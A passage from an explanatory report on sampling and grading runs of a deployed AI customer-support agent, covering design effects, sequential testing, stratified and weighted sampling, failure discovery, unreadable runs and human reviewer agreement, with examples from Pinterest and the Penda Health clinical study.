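
1 + (m − 1)r

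With five runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the team would need about 2,300 reviews to match the precision of 1,280 independent ones. Conversely, 1,280 reviews collected this way have an *effective sample size* of about 710.

The design effect depends on how many runs per customer enter the sample. If every customer had five runs in the week and the team drew 1,280 of the 20,000 at random, each sampled run would share its customer with only about 0.25 other sampled runs on average. The design effect would then be about 1.05, small enough to ignore. The design effect of 1.8 applies when reviewers open a customer's history and grade all five runs, which is tempting because they have already read the background.

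Larger groups can make estimates even less precise, even when the correlation is weak. Suppose the agent serves 20 shops and the team samples 64 runs from each. If runs from the same shop have a correlation of 0.02, perhaps because some shops have clearer return policies, the design effect is 2.26. Reviewing more runs from the same 20 shops would help less than adding shops.

Miller measured the effect on real tests of language models. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times larger, which is equivalent to losing roughly eight-ninths of the sample. In RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. A team therefore has to estimate the correlation from its own graded runs by calculating *clustered standard errors*, which account for how far grades in the same group move together. Bowyer and colleagues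 found that these also give intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small, so a team with few customers in its sample would be wise to draw one run from each.

### Checking the results every day

Reviews arrive over several days, and a team under pressure to launch will look at the results as they come in. This leads to false approvals only if the team releases the agent on the first day the results look good enough.

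The address-leak test shows how this happens. An agent whose true leak rate is exactly 1% should fail the test. On Monday the team reviews 299 runs and will approve the agent if none contains a leak, which gives this agent a 5% chance of approval, as intended. If there is one leak, the team extends the review to 473 runs on Tuesday and approves the agent if there is still only one. If the agent fails again, the team extends the review to 628 runs on Wednesday and allows two leaks. Each test is sound on its own, but the agent gets three chances to pass, so its chance of approval rises to 7.6% by Tuesday and 9.3% by Wednesday.

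Checking the results more often makes the problem much worse. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) studied how to compare AI agents by having them play poker. In a simulated leaderboard with no real difference between agents, an evaluator who kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result wrongly declared a difference 61% of the time.

The simplest fix is to decide the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% equally among them. With three looks, each can have at most a 1.67% chance of approving a bad agent. Approval at the first look then requires 408 clean runs instead of 299, but the overall chance of a false approval stays at or below 5%.

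*Group sequential testing*, developed for settings such as clinical trials, does this more efficiently because it accounts for the overlap between successive looks (Tuesday's total includes Monday's runs). *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies a version called Pocock's method to AI models, which uses the same strict cut-off at every planned look. With five looks, for example, a significance cut-off of about 1.6% at each look keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

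Arviv and colleagues tried this on 206 models that interpret images and text, and report an 80% cost saving for a team that accepts a margin of 2.5 points. Much of that saving comes from accepting the wider margin instead of running the whole benchmark. That margin would be too wide to be much use for an agent that fails in 3.45% of runs. Their method also relies on the normal approximation, so the exact test with a divided error rate is safer when there are only a handful of failures.

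If the team can't say in advance how often it will check the results, it can use a *confidence sequence*. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define this as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes, but the interval at any given moment is wider. When Li and colleagues recalculated the false poker results with a confidence sequence, nearly all of them disappeared. The method still detected the larger of two real differences in every case within 5,000 hands, and the smaller one in 81% of cases.

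Some statisticians hold that a conclusion is valid whatever rule a team uses to stop reviewing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues this using a Bayesian approach, which starts with a range of plausible failure rates and updates it as results arrive. The updated range depends on the data and the starting assumptions but not on why the team stopped. This is correct about what to believe after seeing the data, but it doesn't limit how often a bad agent is approved. If the team in the address-leak example started by treating all leak rates as equally likely and required 95% certainty that the true rate was below 1%, it would approve at almost exactly the same three points. An agent with a 1% leak rate would still pass about 9% of the time. A company that wants to cap false approvals should therefore plan its looks even if it reports Bayesian intervals.

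Stopping early because of bad results can't cause a false approval, though frequent checks will raise the number of false alarms. Netflix uses sequential tests to decide when to stop as it releases new software to a small group first, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). The tests run continuously, control the false-alarm rate and can halt a faulty release automatically. Netflix's performance measurements don't need grading, but a team that relies on human reviewers can check only as often as new grades come in. It may therefore make sense to look for trouble after every batch but consider approval only at two or three planned points.

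## Choosing which runs to review

A random sample measures the overall failure rate, but it provides little information about uncommon, costly requests such as refunds. It is also a slow way to discover unexpected kinds of failure. A team can find these faster by reviewing runs where trouble seems likely, such as those that drew complaints or were unusually long.

Research on testing models similarly distinguishes estimating performance from finding failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that "active testing" methods usually allocate effort to estimate a model's performance. The paper instead ranks test prompts that remain unresolved after a few tries, so that further tries go where a hidden failure is most likely.

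Averaging the results of a search gives a false failure rate, as averaging users' ratings does, because the runs aren't a random sample. Suppose the support team reads 100 random runs and 100 runs that drew complaints, and finds three or four failures in the first group and 60 in the second. It would calculate a failure rate of about 32%, when the true rate is 3.45%. If it read more runs with complaints next week, the figure would go up even if the agent hadn't changed.

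### Weighting an uneven sample

A team can review some kinds of runs at a higher rate and still estimate the overall failure rate correctly, as long as it knows each run's chance of selection. To do this, it weights each reviewed run by 1 divided by that chance.

Suppose the team reviews 200 of the week's 1,000 refund runs and 200 of the 19,000 other runs. On average, it will find 24 failures among the refund runs and 6 among the others. That is 30 out of 400, or 7.5%, more than twice the true rate. But each refund run had a 1-in-5 chance of selection, so it counts as 5 runs, and each other run had a 1-in-95 chance, so it counts as 95. The weighted number of failures is 24 × 5 + 6 × 95 = 690, which is 3.45% of 20,000.

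A *stratum* is a group of runs that the team samples at its own rate, like the refunds here. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of written instructions for agents, used strata because its categories of wording ranged in size from 5,266 distinct passages to about 247,000. A simple random sample would have included almost nothing from the rare categories, so the study drew roughly equal numbers from each stratum and then reweighted them. It put any passage that matched several categories into the rarest one. A support team also needs a rule for assigning each conversation to one stratum, because a conversation can cover both a refund and a warranty, and its chance of selection is hard to calculate if it belongs to two strata.

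Samples can also be uneven by accident. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 individual tool calls and acknowledges that this over-represents deployments that make many calls. A support team would have the same problem if it sampled turns and reported the result as a failure rate for runs, because a 20-turn run would be ten times as likely to be picked as a two-turn run. Langfuse applies its filters and sampling rate to "observations", the recorded steps inside a trace, so a team using it should check what it is sampling. The easiest solution is to sample from a list of run numbers.

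Weighting can't correct for runs that had no chance of selection, such as Spanish conversations that a filter dropped. A team also can't weight runs that somebody picked by hand, because nobody knows how likely that person was to pick each one. It therefore helps to store the reason for selection with every review, plus the chance of selection where it is known.

### Four ways to spend 400 reviews

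Suppose the support team can do 400 reviews a week. In a simple random sample, about 20 of them would be refund runs. The standard error would be 0.91 percentage points for the overall failure rate but 7.3 points for the refund failure rate. If the true refund failure rate were 12%, the team could easily find one failure among the 20 and report 5%, or find four and report 20%.

An even split of 200 and 200 cuts the standard error for refunds to 2.3 points. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes even splits as the standard design when every stratum needs similar precision. It used one to check a model judge, with 15 answers from each of nine models, and notes that the unweighted results describe the sample and not the benchmark's raw output.

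The even split makes the overall estimate worse, though. The standard error of a weighted overall rate is

√( Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

where Wₕ is a stratum's share of all runs, pₕ its failure rate and nₕ its number of reviews. Ordinary runs are 95% of the total, so almost all the uncertainty comes from them, and the even split leaves only 200 reviews to cover them. The overall standard error rises from 0.91 to 1.15 points.

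To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the team would use *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) lists it alongside equal and proportional allocation as one of the main ways to divide a reviewing budget. Each stratum receives reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its grades:

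nₕ = n × Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) / Σ Nₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

Here n is the total number of reviews and Nₕ is the number of runs in the stratum. For ordinary runs, the product is 19,000 × 0.171, or about 3,241. For refunds, it is 1,000 × 0.325, or about 325. Refunds therefore get about 36 of the 400 reviews, or 9%, which is nearly twice their 5% share of traffic.

The team may care more about harm than about the number of failures. If it decides that one failed refund does as much harm as 20 ordinary failures, it multiplies the refund term by 20, and refunds get about 267 reviews. The table compares the four designs. Its last column gives the standard error of the week's total harm, counting 1 point for an ordinary failure and 20 for a failed refund. The true total is 570 + 120 × 20 = 2,970 points.

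| Design | Refund reviews | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, refund rate | Standard error, weekly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20 | 0.91 points | 7.3 points | about 1,550 |
| Best for the overall rate | 36 | 0.89 points | 5.4 points | about 1,100 |
| Even split | 200 | 1.15 points | 2.3 points | about 510 |
| Best for harm | 267 | 1.41 points | 2.0 points | about 490 |

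These figures slightly overstate the error for the week itself in designs that review a fifth or more of all refund runs. Even so, oversampling risky runs greatly improves estimates of harm but barely improves the estimate of the overall failure rate. Even the best allocation for estimating the overall rate helps only as much as about 19 extra random reviews. A team that wants only the overall rate can therefore sample at random.

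The multiplier of 20 is a judgement, but managers probably don't need to agree on its exact value. The even split estimates harm almost as well as the design based on a multiplier of exactly 20, and it gives a more precise estimate of the overall rate.

Stratifying can help much more in other settings. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains that stratifying removes the variance that comes from differences between strata. Pinterest reports that stratifying its search queries cut the smallest change it could detect by an order of magnitude, although cheap model labels also allowed much larger samples. For the support agent, the difference between refunds and other runs accounts for only about 1% of the variance, because most refund runs succeed and some ordinary runs fail.

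The formula also needs failure rates that the team doesn't have yet. The team could estimate them by grading a small pilot batch first, but *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) warns that a pilot uses part of the budget, adds a round of reviewing, and can bias the result if the team pools the pilot grades with the later ones. For example, a pilot with 20 refund runs has about an 8% chance of containing no refund failures. The formula would then treat the refund failure rate as zero and assign refunds no further reviews, so the estimate would stay at zero. A pilot with many failures would lead to more reviews, which would pull the estimate back towards the true rate. The pooled estimate would therefore be too low on average.

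It is simpler to fix the split in advance, using last month's rates or a rough guess. Adjusting the split more precisely brings only small gains. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) studied uneven allocation for teams that also use a model judge, and found that it saved at most 12.9% of human reviews, in a case where the judge was far more reliable in one stratum than in the other.

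### Pinterest's daily sample

Two strata are easy to manage by hand, but a system can also give every item its own chance of selection. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has what seems to be the most fully described system of this kind. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. The system grades images and videos, but its sampling method could also work for agent runs.

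Each item gets a weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views the item received that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. If two images each have 1,000 views, one with a risk score of 0.8 is then about 40 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.02.

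The small number ε is a floor that keeps an item selectable even if its risk score is close to zero. Items not yet scored get a stand-in value, such as the day's median, so they stay selectable too.

To pick items from a stream too large to hold in memory, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item and calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's sampling weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, up to the day's budget. A language model then labels the chosen items, and people check a random subsample of its labels.

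The estimate reverses the uneven selection. If p is an item's chance of coming up on any one draw and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views is

Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

with both sums taken over the sample. The risk score affects only which items the system labels and never counts as a label itself, so a bad score shouldn't bias the result. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by making the score progressively less informative. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value in relative terms, but the confidence intervals became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration.

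Very uneven weights carry a cost, which Pinterest tracks with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Each reviewed item's weight is the number of items it represents. For the support team's even split, with 200 weights of 5 and 200 of 95, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 221, but the 400 reviews estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 251 random ones would. The formula gives a lower figure because it uses only the weights, not where the failures are.

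In Pinterest's simulation with 10,000 labels a day, using the risk score cut the effective sample size to 43% of the labels. The confidence interval was still about 46% narrower than with selection by views alone, because the sample contained nearly four times as many violations, which more than made up for the uneven weights. Pinterest therefore tracks the number of violations in the sample as well as the effective sample size.

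To set up the system for a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend these steps:

1. Decide how small a weekly change the team needs to detect, make a rough guess at the current rate, and work out the effective sample size this requires.
2. Start with ν at 1, and try γ at both 0 (ignoring risk) and 1.
3. Run both versions for a few days at the planned budget, recording the effective sample size, the number of violations and the width of the interval.
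4. Raise γ only until the sample contains enough violations, and keep the effective sample size above the required minimum.

The simulation shows the risk of taking the last step too far. Raising γ from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the labels. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

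In a year of daily production runs, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0 to 11.4, depending on the policy. Pinterest also claims that the whole system costs less than a tenth as much as human review and delivers labels about 15 times faster. Those savings come from labelling with a language model, so a team that copied only the sampling method wouldn't get them. In the simulation, the sampling method alone had the same benefit as collecting about 3.4 times as many labels. Pinterest reported all the production figures itself and keeps the actual violation rates confidential.

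For a new support agent, each run happens once, so C would be 1 unless the team wanted to weight runs by the money at stake. The team probably has no tested risk score, and it has 400 reviews a week, while Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy. With so few reviews, a tiny floor on the selection probability isn't enough to keep one run from distorting the results. A run with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection stands for 1,000 runs, so if it were selected and failed, it alone would add five percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

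*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, uses a stronger safeguard called defensive sampling. It mixes the original, untargeted distribution into the targeted one, which caps the weights. If the support team drew 40 of its 400 reviews at random from all runs, no run could stand for more than about 500 others. The team could instead use two or three strata, which would be easier to explain and probably nearly as good.

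### Searching for new kinds of failure

None of these designs is very good at finding rare, unexpected failures. Suppose the agent sometimes keeps using the old order number after a customer corrects it, and this spoils 20 of the week's 20,000 runs. A random sample of 400 runs has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

Suppose 500 of the runs contain two different order numbers, and 15 of the 20 failures are among them. If reviewers read 40 of those 500 runs at random, they have about a 70% chance of seeing the problem, with a tenth of the work. Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend looking for signals like this, including particular sequences of tool calls, retries and unusually long traces, in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*

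It is hard to know which signals to look for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests starting with the 20 most recent failed runs and reading each from the first request to the final state. Reviewers write free-form notes and record the first failure that changed the outcome. They also include runs that look successful but skipped verification. The team then expands the set to about 100 runs, deliberately mixing task types, outcomes, tools and model versions, and sorts the notes into five to ten classes of failure. The frequency of each class helps the team decide what to measure first, but it can't be used as a failure rate because the runs were hand-picked.

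Software can help reviewers choose a varied set of runs. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system, built by the security company Rival, that turns every step of every run into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The system then groups steps whose numbers are close together. It uses a language model only to name each group from a few examples, which keeps the cost low enough to cover millions of steps. Reviewers can then read a run or two from each group instead of spending all their time on delivery questions.

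Clustering can miss failures because it groups text by similarity, not correctness. "Your refund is on its way" reads the same whether or not the agent issued the refund, so the broken-kettle run from earlier would sit among hundreds of good ones. The order of the steps is more informative. Once every step belongs to a group, each run becomes a sequence of groups, and Dar suggests using established methods to find unusual sequences. A promise of money with no refund call before it might stand out. Plain text search could also find it, by listing runs where the agent used its usual wording for a refund but never called the refund tool.

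Dar admits that long blocks of code can distort the groups and that old categories can fit new behaviour badly. *Taxi* is also a report by the system's maker, so its claims that the system is useful need independent testing.

*AgentCompass* (2025) uses clustering differently. It first identifies errors in each trace and then groups similar ones. This can show that 50 separate errors share one cause, but it can't reveal an error that the first stage missed. The first stage can also report too many errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will always find one, however trivial, and that the resulting groups will exaggerate how often things go wrong. The question put to the model therefore needs an explicit "no issues" option.

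Complaints are often the quickest way to find runs worth reviewing. A team can learn more from a complaint by identifying what was distinctive about the run and then looking for the same pattern in runs nobody complained about. If one customer reports that the agent promised a refund that never arrived, the team can then check how many other customers had the same problem.

In *active learning*, a technique borrowed from machine learning, the system asks people to label the examples that would help it most. Husain and Shankar describe a walkthrough in which a coding agent clusters traces and offers a reviewer examples from each cluster. After each label, the agent updates its list of failure types and looks for similar or different cases. This can be very efficient, but the first few labels may steer the rest of the search. For example, if a reviewer starts by labeling three rude replies,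 the agent may keep looking for more rude replies.

Husain and Shankar therefore advise keeping some random traces in every batch, to catch problems that the current signals miss. They also suggest exploring widely at first and relying more on signals as the team learns what goes wrong.

Once a search has found a problem, the team can measure how common it is. Next week, the team could make runs with two order numbers a separate stratum and draw 50 of them at random. Each run would have a known chance of selection, so its review could count towards the failure rate. Reviews from the original search shouldn't count unless the team drew those runs at random from a defined group and recorded their chances of selection.

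### Runs that nobody can read

Reviewers cannot always read the runs the team samples, although every design so far assumes they can. Some customers opt out of having people read their conversations, some business contracts forbid storing them, and some traces reach reviewers with the important details redacted.

Some of these limits come from model providers' policies. OpenAI keeps logs of requests to its models for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse, but approved business customers can choose "zero data retention". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company then doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request, except images it flags as possible child abuse material. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, required business customers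 to accept 30 days of retention for two of its strongest models, a rule it has since said it will soften.

These policies cover only the provider's copy of the data. A company that runs a support agent on OpenAI's models can still keep its own traces if its customers allow it. It has to set this up itself, because the provider may store nothing or may delete old runs after a month. A vendor that has promised its clients it will store nothing doesn't have this option.

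In some large studies of live AI use, people couldn't read the raw data, and some customers' data was left out. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, used an "eyes-off" system in which no person could see the raw conversations. It excluded educational institutions and data that had to stay within Microsoft's EU boundary. Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls in its study of agent autonomy and says it couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, for privacy reasons. When it later let outside researchers study about 750,000 conversations, Anthropic included no data from its Team, Enterprise or API customers. The coding sessions came only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

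Such samples can still be very informative about the people in them. But classification errors are hard to catch when nobody can compare the labels with the text. Anthropic had the outside researchers test their questions on public conversations they could read. Those conversations leaned towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on them gave misleading results on real traffic. A support team could have the same problem if it tested its model judge only on conversations from customers who had agreed to let reviewers read them.

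Missing runs bias a failure rate when they fail more or less often than the rest. Suppose 6,000 of the support agent's 20,000 weekly runs come from business clients whose contracts forbid review. These clients make more complicated requests, and 360 of their runs fail, or 6%. The other 14,000 runs contain the remaining 330 failures. A perfect review of every readable run would give a failure rate of 2.4%, but the true rate is 3.45%. As with users' ratings, collecting more grades wouldn't correct the error.

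The team can at least put bounds on the overall failure rate. The readable failures alone amount to 1.65% of all runs. If every unreadable run had also failed, the rate would be 31.65%, so without further assumptions the true rate could be anywhere between those figures. If the team has good reason to believe that no more than 10% of the business runs fail, the range shrinks to between 1.65% and 4.65%. Sampling error widens that range, but it may still be narrow enough for a decision.

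Records without conversation text can help narrow the range. The team may be allowed to know that a run involved a refund, how many steps it took and whether a payment went through. If business clients ask for refunds more often, weighting the readable runs to match those clients' mix of requests will remove some of the bias. This assumes that a business refund is as likely to fail as a consumer one, which the team can't check without reading some business runs. It could ask a few clients for permission to review a small random sample, although the clients who agree may be the satisfied ones.

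The team could also run automatic checks where the data is already stored and send back only the results. OpenAI is testing such a system, which looks for misuse in stored conversations and reports a category and a severity without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. A similar system could instead count runs where the agent promised a refund but the payment record shows none, though nobody on the team could look at doubtful cases.

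Redaction can cause an error that is harder to notice, because it can hide the agent's mistake from the reviewer. In the earlier example of the customer with two pairs of headphones, the agent refunded the $45 pair when the $80 pair was broken. If software had blanked out prices and order numbers, a reviewer would see a polite conversation and a completed refund, and might well pass the run. Replacing each detail with a consistent label, such as "order A" and "order B", hides the customer's data but keeps the mistake visible.

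Waiting a few days before grading lets refunds settle, but it also gives customers time to delete their conversations, and they may be more likely to delete the ones that went badly. The team should draw its sample on the day of the runs and record any that later become unavailable. If it replaces missing runs without recording them, nobody will know how many are missing.

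## Organising human review and paying for experts

The sample sizes so far assume that reviewers grade every run correctly. But qualified people who read the same work against the same rule often disagree, and their mistakes matter most when failures are rare. A random sample of 400 runs from the hypothetical support agent will contain about 14 failures. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good runs. That reviewer will report about 11 real failures and 8 false ones, a failure rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 3.45%. The team therefore needs a review procedure that reduces these errors and helps it estimate how many remain.

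### Choosing and training reviewers

The team can go through the grading rule line by line and ask who could settle each point. A careful support worker can check whether a payment record shows the right refund, but a clinician is needed to judge whether advice about a drug was safe.

A professional licence isn't always enough, because the right answer may depend on local rules. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, to Japan. In HealthBench, physicians wrote grading criteria for each conversation. A model graded the same answers twice, once with the adapted criteria and once with plain translations. Where the wording differed, 17.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% from random variation when grading was repeated. A doctor who relies on another country's guidelines could make similar mistakes, as could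 a support worker who knows a different shop's return policy.

To train reviewers, the team needs runs whose grades have already been agreed. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), 108 physicians graded records from clinics in Nairobi. Three physicians on the research team first agreed on an example of every possible score. The graders then had a training session by video call and frequent "office hours" where they could ask about unclear cases.

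A support team could do this on a smaller scale. New reviewers grade 30 old runs, discuss every difference with the person who owns the policy, and then grade another 30 without help. About half of the practice runs should be failures, because with the usual mix a reviewer who passed everything would be right more than 96% of the time.

### What reviewers shouldn't see

Reviewers who know that a run comes from the new version may look harder for faults or be more forgiving. If they can see that the model judge passed the run, they may only skim it. The second problem is probably worse, because the team will later use the human grades to check the judge, and reviewers who follow its verdicts will make it look more accurate than it is.

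The grading screen should therefore show the trace, the evidence and the rule, but hide the version, the judge's verdict, any earlier reviewer's grade and why the run was selected. A reviewer who knows that a customer complained, for example, will expect a failure. The physicians in the Nairobi case didn't know which clinicians had used an AI tool, or even that the study was about one.

Reviewers may still recognise a new version from its style, such as a different greeting. Mixing both versions in every batch and giving each reviewer some of each at least prevents one version from being graded mostly by the strictest reviewer or at the end of a long day.

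### Second grades and disagreements

If only one person grades each run, nobody can tell how much the result depends on the grader. Korom and colleagues had a second physician grade about a quarter of their cases. The support team could do the same with 100 of its 400 runs. Two reviewers like the invented one above would disagree on about five of them, which is too few to learn much from in one week, but the disagreements collected over a month or two would be informative.

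The team should choose those 100 runs at random rather than try to guess which ones are hard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Features such as length and wording worked only slightly better than chance, and embeddings of the full text didn't work at all.

When two reviewers disagree, the team needs a way to reach a final grade. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a standard procedure from a clinical trial. Two physicians independently judged each reported event, then discussed any difference. If they still couldn't agree, a third physician decided. A team that follows this procedure should store the two original grades along with the final one, because it can't measure disagreement from the final grades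 alone.

Recording why the reviewers disagreed also helps. One may have overlooked a tool result. If the rule allows two readings, as with the parcel left at a neighbour's, the policy owner has to choose between them. If the reviewers lacked a fact, the team should add it to the grading screen. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Better information should therefore help, but probably not much, since these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

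A cheaper option is to give a second reading only to runs that the first reviewer marked as failures. In the invented example, this would remove the eight false failures but not catch the three missed ones, so the estimate would fall from 4.7%, which is too high, to about 2.8%, which is too low. Grading all 400 runs twice and having an adjudicator settle the 20 or so disagreements would give roughly 3.35%, if the adjudicator were always right and the two reviewers' errors were independent. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult failures, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

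### Tracking each reviewer

If the team assigns runs at random, an unusually strict or lenient reviewer should stand out, but only after a while. If typical reviewers fail an average of 19 out of 400 runs a month, chance alone will put most of their monthly counts between 11 and 27.

Removing outlier reviewers may also achieve little. In the HealthBench data, differences in the physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the grades of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. But OpenAI had screened these physicians, so a newly hired group might vary more.

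A team that slips old runs into later rounds to detect drifting standards can also use them to test individual reviewers, provided the runs have settled verdicts and the team changes the names and order numbers. A reviewer who catches 13 of 20 planted failures probably needs help, and one who catches 18 is doing well. Planted runs don't count towards the failure rate.

They can also show whether reviewers get worse as they tire. Errors are easy to miss in long traces, particularly when the agent failed to do something. To notice that the agent never issued the refund it promised for the broken kettle, a reviewer has to remember the promise while reading the tool calls. In Luo and Gao's study, people working alone missed about a third of the failures.

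The team can plant similar failures early and late in reviewers' sessions, measure how much detection declines, and limit session length accordingly. The review screen can show the agent's last message beside a list of every action that changed a record, so reviewers have less to remember. Asking reviewers for a separate answer to each statement in the rule makes it harder for them to pass a run on a general impression.

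### How often experts agree

The HealthBench data contain 60,896 grades in which 186 physicians judged whether an answer met a single criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, less than the roughly 35% expected if they had passed answers at random at their overall rate of 77%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with both figures ranging from 55% to 75%.

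Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. The analysis measured an answer's quality from the same grades, which by itself creates part of this pattern, but a weaker version remained after a correction. Many support runs are much easier to judge than medical advice, since a payment record shows whether the refund was right. Reviewers should therefore agree more often about refunds than these physicians did, except on borderline runs.

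Physicians still disagree when the criteria are prepared more carefully. In the Japanese version, specialists edited the criteria and other physicians reviewed them, yet two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of grades before adjudication, a kappa of 0.51, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. OpenAI has since released a successor for clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. OpenMFM's review of it, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), reports that three or more physicians adjudicated every example across three rounds.

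Experts outside medicine also disagree when grading. *GDPval* (2025), another OpenAI test, covers work from 44 occupations, including some in finance and insurance. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. On a set of 220 tasks, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66%. These percentages aren't comparable with HealthBench's, because choosing the better of two reports is a different task from deciding whether one passes.

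Such results limit what the team can learn about a model judge. If the judge disagrees with one expert on a third of the cases, the expert may be wrong in some of them. The runs used to check the judge therefore need settled reference labels, even if the team can afford only one grade for each of the other runs.

### The Penda Health study

Korom and colleagues provide a full example of experts grading live work. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, and its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but makes every decision, so the study tested an adviser rather than an agent that acts alone.

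From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics had the tool. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 for the first group, which produces the published total. That figure probably has two digits swapped, since the paper's breakdowns by date and by district both add up to 20,589.

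The researchers drew 5,666 visits at random, about one in seven. They had 108 physicians read the de-identified records and score the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The physicians knew that the visits took place in Kenya and what resources the clinics had, and 29 of them came from Kenya. Where two physicians graded the same visit (1,387 cases), each grade counted half.

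In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

Despite their training, agreement between the physicians on whether a visit contained an error was low, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. The paper's figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. At those rates, two physicians would agree on whether the treatment contained an error about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins.

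The comparison between the groups can still be sound. The physicians didn't know who had the tool, so their random mistakes should have affected both groups alike, and averaging over thousands of visits reduces the effect of those mistakes. The 57% is much less reliable, because averaging doesn't correct a standard that is too strict or too lenient. A team deciding whether an agent fails in fewer than 5% of runs relies on an absolute rate like this, so it needs better agreement than a team that only compares two versions.

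Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the visits with the same instructions. The table shows the reduction in errors that each grader found:

| Part of the visit | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

For treatment, GPT-4.1's estimate of the benefit was about 70% larger than the physicians' estimate. Its 95% interval (19.4% to 23.7%) is entirely above theirs (6.8% to 18.3%).

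Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians with the tool may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly, since a model was checking their notes all day. Their notes did become longer. If that explanation is right, the models' ratings overstated the benefit.

But the physicians may also have understated the tool's effect, because random grading errors shrink the measured difference. Suppose the true error rate is 50% without a tool and 40% with it, a relative reduction of 20%. Graders who miss a fifth of the errors and wrongly flag a fifth of the good visits would report 50% and 44%, a relative reduction of 12%. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

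The models agreed with individual physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. Korom and colleagues see this as a reason to use model grades more widely, once physicians have checked a subset. That seems reasonable, but the treatment result is a warning against relying on agreement alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* criticises the common practice of dropping human grades once agreement looks high enough, since high agreement doesn't show that humans and models are grading the same thing.

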